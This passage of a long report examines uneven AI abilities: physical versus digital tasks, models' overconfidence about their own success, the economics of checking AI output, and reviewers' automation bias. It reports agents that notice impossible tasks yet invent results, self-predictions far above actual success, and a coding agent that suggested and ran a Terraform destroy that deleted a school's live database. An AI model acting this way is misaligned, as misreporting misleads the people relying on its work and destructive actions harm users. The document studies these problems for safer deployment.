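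Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the stack was unstable but kept looking for ways to make the original arrangement work, and it failed in all three rounds. In another task, two cubes had to end up one above the other in mid-air. The robot could have held both at once, but the model looked for an invisible base.

Ghugare and colleagues think that the models explore too little. The models tried whatever seemed most likely to work and rarely ran an experiment just to learn something. They solved easier tasks with up to nine cubes, so they could evidently use the coordinates. The models tested were among the strongest in March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

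### Bodies and world models

The most ambitious explanation is that language models are the wrong kind of system for physical work. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, argues that a system can act sensibly only if it can predict what its actions will do, and he thinks almost no current AI agents can. He called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" in an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*.

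LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. It would learn from video and other sensor data as well as text. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun's main evidence is that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, takes a similar view in *From Words to Worlds*. Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and wants world models that can generate consistent 3D scenes and predict how actions change them. The essay also claims that leading models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. That claim was too strong even in 2025, when GPT-5 had reached human level at estimating measurements in the EASI tests.

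The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closer to saying that a model needs a body of its own, which neither LeCun nor Li claims. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that robots cannot learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because videos don't record force or touch. Of the three, his argument is the most relevant to a clamp, because the difference between holding a part and crushing it may not be visible.

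All three have companies with a stake in the argument. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, World Labs sells them, and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots on wheels. This does not make them wrong, but language models have since done several things that such arguments suggested they could not. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists the standard objections to letting these models control robots, that they react too slowly and understand space and causation poorly. Isola wrote in September that the limitations were "starting to melt away".

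Tang and colleagues' results are particularly hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that training language models is a dead end. Their model has no separate world model, and most of its skill depends on written reasoning. It succeeded in 21.9% of attempts on LIBERO when it reasoned briefly before each move, and 74.4% when it reasoned at length. It is hard to see why the extra reasoning would help so much if the model could not predict anything about the results of its movements. LeCun could reply that the model has learned a world model internally, but then training a language model would be one way to get a world model.

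Terraform's plan command also fits LeCun's definition, since it takes the current state of a network and a proposed change and predicts the result. An agent that edits a network can therefore use a reliable predictor that somebody else wrote, while an agent that plans a cut in brass usually has no comparable predictor for the vice. On this reading, the argument about world models is largely the same as the argument about simulation. World Labs seems to be moving in the same direction, since its article *Real-to-sim-to-real* (2026) promotes simulation for training and testing robots.

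Brooks's argument has held up better. RAI Institute's *handheld robotic data collection* says that tasks with several steps, fast movement and careful use of force, such as changing a light switch, are still well beyond what robots can do reliably.

### Documented work and checkable work

If digital work were simply easy for models and physical work hard, then documentation and automatic checks would add little to the explanation. But both kinds of work include tasks with and without each of these advantages:

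| | A computer can check the result | A computer cannot easily check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Well documented** | Infrastructure: correct an argument in a Terraform file. Physical: calculate the speed of a block on a pulley. | Infrastructure: upgrade a live database by following the manual. Physical: support a long part on a lathe by following a handbook. |
| **Seldom documented** | Infrastructure: repair an unfamiliar fault in a test copy of an application. Physical: build an unusual stack of cubes in a simulator. | Infrastructure: decide whether anyone still needs an unlabelled server. Physical: clamp the thin brass part without bowing it. |

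The server has more in common with the brass part than with the Terraform file. With the server and the brass part, most of the relevant knowledge is in the heads of a few experienced people, and a mistake may become apparent only after it has caused damage.

Handbook advice does not help much unless someone can check whether it fits the case. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave textbook advice when it suggested using a tailstock for the brass part, but it took a machinist to see that a tailstock was unlikely to work there.

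A task can also move from one cell to another. If developers add realistic clamps and bending to *MillBill*'s simulator, a computer will be able to check plans for holding a thin part, even if machinists write nothing more about it.

Checks seem to matter more than documentation, at least for training. The cube stacks and Tang and colleagues' robot tasks are both in the bottom left cell, where tasks have little documentation but offer plenty of practice. Models from early 2026 failed at the harder stacks, but the robot experiments show how much practice can improve performance on such tasks. No benchmark covers all four cells on a common scale, so the table can be used to classify tasks but not to predict scores.

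### Predictions about spatial tests

Models improved quickly in 2026 at finding mistakes in assembled furniture, and one tied the human score for drawing floor plans. The four explanations predict different things about such tests:

| Explanation | Prediction | Comparison with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | Scores rise slowly until people record much more physical skill | Poor fit, unless companies quietly collected the data |
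| Automatic checks | Scores rise quickly where a program can mark the answers | Good fit for floor plans and simulated robots |
| Poor perception | Scores rise quickly as vision improves, and text-only tests show little gap | Partial fit, since there was a gap in text too |
| Body or world model | Language models stay well below people | Poor fit for floor plans, better for tasks that involve force |

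The explanation based on automatic checks fits the evidence well partly because of how benchmarks are made. A benchmark needs some way to mark answers, so nearly every test with a long record of scores is one that a computer can check. These records would not show it if models made no progress at all on the tasks in the right-hand column of the earlier table. The leading companies also do not publish enough about their training to confirm that they trained their models on spatial problems.

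The Princeton test of whether photographs show the same place gives more direct evidence, because training on the task helped so much, while 杨 reports that better prompts and standard 3D reconstruction software helped only slightly. The models' earlier poor performance apparently came from a lack of relevant training rather than the lack of a body. The training used correct answers instead of trial and error, so the result fits both Bhatia's point about gaps in the data and the argument about checks.

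Part of the jump in robot control may be only apparent, because few people had tried the strongest models before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) points out that robotics laboratories had mostly used small language models and trained them on their own data. This can't explain the whole jump, though, since GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 through the same control interface.

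The fast progress has also led to claims that overstate the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored below people on floor plans and mistook the taut plough chains for slack ones. Yet IT之家's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026) reports that Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, said in September that the model had eliminated the human lead in spatial reasoning.

An experiment on clamping could distinguish between the explanations better than another floor-plan test. Researchers could train a language model by trial and error in a simulator with realistic vices and bending metal, then have machinists try its plans on real parts. If the plans worked on real parts, that would count against the view that models need written know-how or a body. If they worked only in the simulator, that would support Lee's view. If they worked only when the model received exact dimensions as text,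 perception would be the main obstacle.

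## Whether people and models can tell where a model is weak

People can misjudge a model by assuming, as they reasonably would of a colleague, that if it can do a hard task it can also do an easier one. A model that can repair a complicated cloud network may still fail to read the time from a photograph of a clock. Asking the model how likely it is to succeed is also unreliable, because most models overestimate their chances. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished code a 77% chance of being correct on average, when only 22% of it was.

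### From a hard task to an easier one

The inference depends on four premises:

| Premise | Why it usually holds for a colleague | Where it fails for a model |
|---|---|---|
| What is harder for people is harder for whoever does the job | The colleague is a person too | AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad while leading models still misread clocks |
| Anyone who can do the hard task learned the easier ones first | Machinists make simple parts before difficult ones | Bhatia's puzzle model solved scrambled boards but failed on one that was a single move from the solution |
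| One success shows a lasting ability | A skilled engineer rarely forgets how to edit a network | On the infrastructure tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved at least once in five attempts, it succeeded only 70% of the time |
| Someone out of their depth will notice and say so | People often do, though many are overconfident | Most models predict success at many tasks they then fail |

People seem to assume that a model that is good at one task will be good at others. In experiments reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people lowered their opinion of an AI more when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one. That is a sensible way to judge a person, but a model's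 failure at an easy task is weaker evidence of how it will do on other tasks.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The 2023 experiment that introduced the term "jagged frontier" tested how well experts cope with an uneven model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to three groups and gave them realistic work. One group had no AI, another had the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

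About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and received quality ratings about 32% higher.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

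| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the answer, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders who rated coherence did not know the correct recommendation. By the study's estimates, a wrong answer written with GPT-4 scored about 7, compared with 6 for a right answer written without it. The comparison is rough because only 105 answers were wrong. The training may also have made people trust GPT-4 too much, although the difference in accuracy between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

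The experiment shows that experts can miss a model's mistake in their own field when the answer reads well. It does not directly test whether success at one task misleads people about the next, because no consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case. It also included only one case that GPT-4 was bad at, and a current model might well solve it.

Later research suggests that people do not always mind failures on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

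Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants bid $0.23 after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people will accept an odd pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. People use calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In this experiment the pattern depended on how complicated the diagram was, but the weaknesses of real models rarely follow such a simple pattern.

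Bids were also only slightly lower when participants had seen more errors. If the tool kept the success rate they had seen, a chance to use it would be worth $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference.

### How people generalise from one answer

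Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

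For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the survey. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

People sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from a model's answer. In one question, football players swapped positions several times, and Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one of them ended up. This made people more confident that it could do the same for another player in a nearly identical question, but it got that one wrong.

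An example in the paper shows how a more capable model can give more wrong answers in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If a user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of questions, a third of its answers are wrong.

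To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's estimates matched their answers. If a person gives the model a chance b of being right, the score for that question is

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much wrong answers count. α is 1 for a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, and 99 for a user who requires 99% confidence. The researchers rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1.

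| Model | Requires 50% confidence | Requires 90% | Requires 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that people gave it a slightly over 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored almost the same. The rescaling also removes any credit for getting fewer questions wrong, which is GPT-4's main advantage. The estimates came from BERT imitating the participants, who had not used these particular models. The results do show that GPT-4's failures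 were no easier to foresee than Alpaca's.

### Knowing the average but not the weak spots

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans treats unevenness as a problem of missing information. In his theory, a user knows how good a model is on average but not how reliable it is on the task at hand.

Gans places tasks along a line. The model knows the answers at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. If the nearest known points are a and b, the expected squared error at a task x between them is

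σ² = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Longer gaps produce larger errors, and a random task is also more likely to fall into a long gap.

Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they consider an average over 6 metres unsafe, they would wrongly judge the bridge safe by relying on the ordinary average.

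Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge becomes safer, but its spans are as uneven as before in relative terms. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as models improve. The explanation assumes new knowledge is scattered as randomly as the old. Developers can also train a model on a known weakness, which would make the gaps more even. Gans treats this as a separate kind of improvement.

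To see why knowing a model's weak spots matters, suppose a workshop has 50 network edits and 50 clamping plans to do. A right answer from a model saves $100 and a wrong one costs $400, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Model A is right 75% of the time on each kind of job. Model B is right on 98% of the edits and 52% of the clamping plans, so it also averages 75%.

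| Jobs given to the model | Gain or loss with model A | Gain or loss with model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | −$2,500 | −$2,500 |
| Only the edits | −$1,250 | +$4,500 |
| Only the clamping plans | −$1,250 | −$7,000 |

A workshop that knows only the averages should reject both models. If it also knows where each model is reliable, it can gain $4,500 by using B for the edits, but it still has no use for A. B, the uneven model, is therefore better for this workshop, but only if the workshop doesn't treat B's success with the edits as a reason to trust B's clamping plans.

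If a wrong answer cost only $100, a model would need to be right just over half the time to be worth using. B would meet that requirement for both kinds of job, so knowing its weak spot would make no difference.

Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured strengths and weaknesses with those its users perceive. A large difference could mean that people are prompting the model badly, or that the benchmarks do not resemble their work.

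### Calibration

A user who does not know where a model is weak could ask the model. The answer is more useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success, and likewise for other percentages. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one.

A model's estimates need to be well calibrated, but they also need to be higher for the tasks it will solve than for those it will fail. If model B gave every job a 75% chance of success, it would be right on average, but the workshop could not tell from these estimates that it should keep the model away from clamping. Researchers measure how well estimates separate successes from failures with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and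 1 is perfect.

Models can predict their own performance on short questions about as well as people can. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites an experiment by Cash and colleagues with trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as the human participants'.

Models are worse at judging where they are weak when predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments. *SciPredict* (2026) found that models were no more accurate when they were more confident or when they rated a prediction as more feasible. They were more accurate on predictions that people rated as more feasible.

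*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that on questions with pictures, a model's stated confidence often changed little when researchers replaced the picture, the reasoning or the answer with something quite different. This was true even of models trained to be well calibrated. A model's confidence can therefore match its accuracy on average without depending much on the particular case.

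### Predictions about agent tasks

Agents have to complete many steps, and they often greatly overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of each model review the first copy's finished changes to large software projects. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success before starting command-line tasks. This second set of tasks is closer to infrastructure work, since some of them involve configuring systems and managing services.

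| Model | Kind of task | Time of prediction | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software projects | After the work | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software projects | After the work | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software projects | After the work | 73% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line | Before the work | 80% | 42% |
| Tmax-9B | Command line | Before the work | 77% | 55% |
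| GLM-5.2 | Command line | Before the work | 86% | 73% |

The models' predictions differ much less than their success rates, so GLM-5.2, a leading open model, looks the least overconfident partly because it succeeds most often. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 0.21 (lower is better). Predicting its average success rate, 73%, for every task would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20.

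Individual predictions can be far off. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that involved login tokens, then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% and succeeded in 26 of 32.

Seeing the finished work did not help the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study judge it. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and from 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident, but GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points for bad code and 8 for good code. That difference makes the estimates more useful, but it could be due to chance.

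Asking several models is also unreliable. For 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. However, the reviewers could not run the code. An agent editing a Terraform file can run the plan command, which should reveal some of the errors they missed.

The evidence on whether agents become more realistic as they work is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident during software tasks. In another study, a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged the work in progress, and its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. The estimates fell slightly more for attempts that went on to succeed, so the drop did not help identify which attempts would fail.

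Experience of failure makes some models more cautious about which tasks they accept. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, which raised its profits, but it did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

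### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent may notice a problem but carry on. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6%). To be correct, the agent had to formally abandon the task for the right reason and not invent a result, so some of the other responses may have been harmless.

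Chen and colleagues then changed the agent's instructions and control software but not the model. In one series of trials, the share of correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8%, although the researchers had used the same tasks to choose the changes. An agent can seem to know its limits simply because it gives up more often. When the researchers used this approach for customer-service tasks, the agent responded correctly to 8 of 32 new impossible tasks both before and after the changes. The number of possible tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9.

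The experiment used tasks that were impossible for anyone, so it did not test whether a model can recognise its own weakness. A model that can't plan how to hold a thin brass part would need to do this, because the task itself is possible.

### Confidence in physical tasks

There is less evidence about physical tasks, and most of it comes from robot controllers trained to imitate demonstrations. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), an early study of these controllers, found that their confidence was poorly calibrated.

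*CalVLA* (2026) explains one reason a robot controller can assign high probabilities to its movements during a failing attempt. Some controllers assign a probability to each possible movement, but training by imitation does not teach them to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. After a missed grasp, a controller may assign a very high probability to lifting because the demonstrator lifted next, even though the gripper is empty.

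These results are not directly comparable with those for coding agents, because the agents gave their estimates in words. For machining, the nearest evidence is that models did not improve their lathe plans by reviewing them. Nobody appears to have asked one model to predict its success at both infrastructure code and machining plans, so it is unknown whether models are more overconfident about physical work than about code.

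### Faults in the Auden course

Even the newest models can miss faults they are able to fix. When Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course, the model used other agents to criticise every word and compare the claims with the sources. Neither Mollick nor other advanced models found any major errors in the result.

The remaining faults were in taste and judgement. The first version was a dull fifteen-week website with tests. After Mollick complained, the model made a childish bell-ringing game. It also confidently explained the poems' rhythm and wording without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

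Mollick is unsure whether this was due to a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or incomplete instructions. Incomplete instructions don't explain the first version, because the request had asked for something fun that would not punish the student. The model had agents to check its facts, but apparently no way to check whether the course was enjoyable.

Fable 5.2 gave a more modest estimate for a business it designed for Mollick, putting its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the experiment before the business launched, so nobody knows whether the estimate was realistic.

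## Deciding when to rely on a model

A model that is right 90% of the time can be worth using for one job and too risky for another. The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do if it went undetected, how likely a check is to catch it, and how much time or money the check takes. Network edits and machining plans often differ most in the last two.

### The value of an answer with and without a check

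Let p be the chance that the model's output is right, V its value if it is right, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Acting on the output without checking it is worth, on average,

unchecked value = pV − (1 − p)L

A check costs c and catches an error with probability d. If a caught error is worth nothing, acting on the output only after a check is worth

checked value = pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

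The better option is the one with the higher value, as long as that value is above zero. Otherwise it is better not to use the model.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at both kinds of job, a right answer is worth $100, and an undetected error costs $5,000. These figures are invented, as are the others in the table, which describe a cheap, effective check on a network edit and a slow, weak check that someone who has never used a lathe makes on a machining plan.

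| | Infrastructure change | Physical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check (c) | $20 | $200 |
| Chance that it catches an error (d) | 90% | 30% |
| Value without the check | 90 − 500 = −$410 | 90 − 500 = −$410 |
| Value with the check | 90 − 50 − 20 = $20 | 90 − 350 − 200 = −$460 |

The model is worth using for the infrastructure change only with the check, and it is not worth using for the physical plan with or without one. Checking the plan costs $200 and prevents an average of only $150 in losses (0.1 × 0.3 × 5,000).

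### Break-even points

Unchecked use is worth more than nothing if

p > L / (V + L)

and checked use if

p > ((1 − d)L + c) / ((1 − d)L + V)

The check is worth its cost as long as (1 − p)dL is greater than c. With the figures above, this gives:

| Best choice | Infrastructure change | Physical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the model | p below 86.7% | p below 98.0% |
| Use it with the check | p from 86.7% to 99.6% | Never |
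| Use it without the check | p above 99.6% | p above 98.0% |

Using the plan with a check is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy, because the check costs more than a right plan is worth. If the part were expensive and a right plan were worth $1,000, the workshop would gain $400 by using the plan unchecked and $350 by using it with the weak check, so it should use the model even at 90% accuracy. A machinist's check that also cost $200 but caught 90% of errors would raise the gain to $650.

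In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a fuller version of this decision, in which a worker also chooses how much effort to put into checking and each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors. They prove that the best choice can change abruptly between doing the job by hand, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one. Two rational workers with almost the same skill at checking can therefore behave very differently.

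Their model also separates the worker's costs from the employer's. Suppose the worker bears only $200 of the $5,000 loss from a bad network edit. Checking then saves the worker an average of $18 and costs $20 in effort, so the worker skips it. The employer, who bears the other $4,800, loses an average of $432 per unchecked edit. A company that wants its staff to check a language model's work may need to give them time to do it.

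### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

If a person could do the job instead, the value of using the model should be compared with the value of having that person do it, not with zero. If an engineer can reliably make the network edit for $60 worth of time, doing it by hand is worth $40, twice as much as using the model. Huang and colleagues account for this option and assume that the worker redoes anything the check rejects. In the example, redoing the rejected edits would add only $3.60, because few edits need it.

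Checks can also reject good work. If the check wrongly rejected a fifth of the correct edits, the value of using the model would fall from $20 to $2. Some of Jouini's Terraform specifications can reject correct code because they require an internal name that isn't in the request.

The assumed 90% chance of catching an infrastructure error is also too high if Terraform is the only checker. In Jouini's tests of GPT-5.4 without documentation, 37.6% of the files were wrong. Terraform rejected 22.6% of all files, so it caught about 60% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the infrastructure change in the example would lose $130. Finding the remaining errors requires a careful reader or a test written for the request.

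### Testing a model on one's own tasks

Nobody knows p exactly. A published benchmark gives an average over its own tasks, and a user's own average can be worse, as Gans's bridge example showed. Prunty and colleagues present their suitability scores as a way to choose which jobs to pilot, but not as a substitute for the pilot.

A team can estimate the model's success rate directly by giving it a sample of the team's past jobs, but the number of jobs needed depends on the decision. If the true success rate were only 86.7%, a run of 21 correct answers would occur less than 5% of the time, so such a run is fair evidence that the infrastructure change is worth using with a check. The team would need 152 correct answers in a row to justify using the physical plan unchecked, and 673 to justify dropping the check on the infrastructure change. These numbers assume that the jobs are independent and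 resemble future work.

A cloud team can easily rerun 21 old change requests and may even be able to rerun 673. A workshop would have to cut 152 parts or have a machinist judge 152 plans. Most workshops will therefore lack the evidence to trust a model's plans unchecked, however good the model is.

It also helps to run each job several times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent an agent is on a task with (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is its success rate over repeated runs. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A team can assign a job to somebody else if the model always fails at it, but needs to check the work every time if the model sometimes fails.

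Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly with recent gains in capability. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model is dependable enough to use unchecked.

A team can also use the same sample to test the check. In the studies of human reviewers described below, researchers planted known errors and counted how many of them the reviewers caught. A team could do this with its own reviewers to measure d instead of guessing it.

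### Second attempts and second models

The easiest check is to ask the model again and see whether the answers agree, but a model often repeats its mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked two versions of the open model Qwen3 each question eight times. On difficult four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74% to 77% of the time when the models reasoned before answering, compared with 61% to 65% when they did not. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

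*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much repeated votes are worth. If the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then N attempts count as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. The paper also tried giving each attempt a different strategy for solving the problem, which did not help.

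Voting can still reduce errors. In Althoubi's study, taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors in mathematics. A similar gain in the worked example would raise p from 90% to 92.5%, but unchecked use would still lose about $280.

A second model is not an independent check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would have had no way to tell which one.

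These studies used questions with short answers. Two models may agree less often on a whole Terraform file or machining plan because there are more ways to write one. But if both models overlook that a thin part will bend, comparing their plans will not reveal the mistake.

### Reviewers who miss errors

People may catch a program's mistakes, but they tend to rely too much on automated work, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

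In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice errors that automatic checks miss. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a planted defect. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

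In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they only did something general, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to check its code. A specific idea of what might be wrong helped more than another general check. For instance, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds. The supplied example did not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund could, because the balance should then be zero.

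Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower reviewers catch more. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-half results.

If a reviewer caught 39% of the infrastructure errors that Terraform missed, the two checks together would catch about 76% of all such errors. With the other figures unchanged, the model would have to be right 94% of the time to be worth using. This estimate combines results from different kinds of code, so it is only a rough guide.

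Reviewers do much worse when they have to approve every small step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, a coding agent that asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

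Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the human testers' reviews would have raised this to only 89.6%, because they caught six commands that the automatic check let through. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic was also arguing for a new product setting. But even if engineers caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

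The decision rule suggests asking people for fewer approvals. If a command can do at most $10 of damage, a check that takes $5 worth of attention is wasteful and makes the reviewer less attentive to the next check. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to human reviewers, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a major weakness.

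People may examine a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. This doesn't prove that they review plans more carefully, since they may reject a harmless plan just because they prefer another approach. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

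### A deleted course database

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

Grigorev was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the school's course platform. Claude had advised keeping the two separate.

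Grigorev was using a new laptop and had left the state file, Terraform's record of what it has built, on the old one. HashiCorp explains that Terraform plans to create everything from scratch if the state is empty. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent was allowed to run commands without asking, so it had started creating them before he stopped it.

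Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's record now described the real course platform instead of the duplicates.

The agent next suggested running Terraform's destroy command, which would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the agent run it. The command deleted the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

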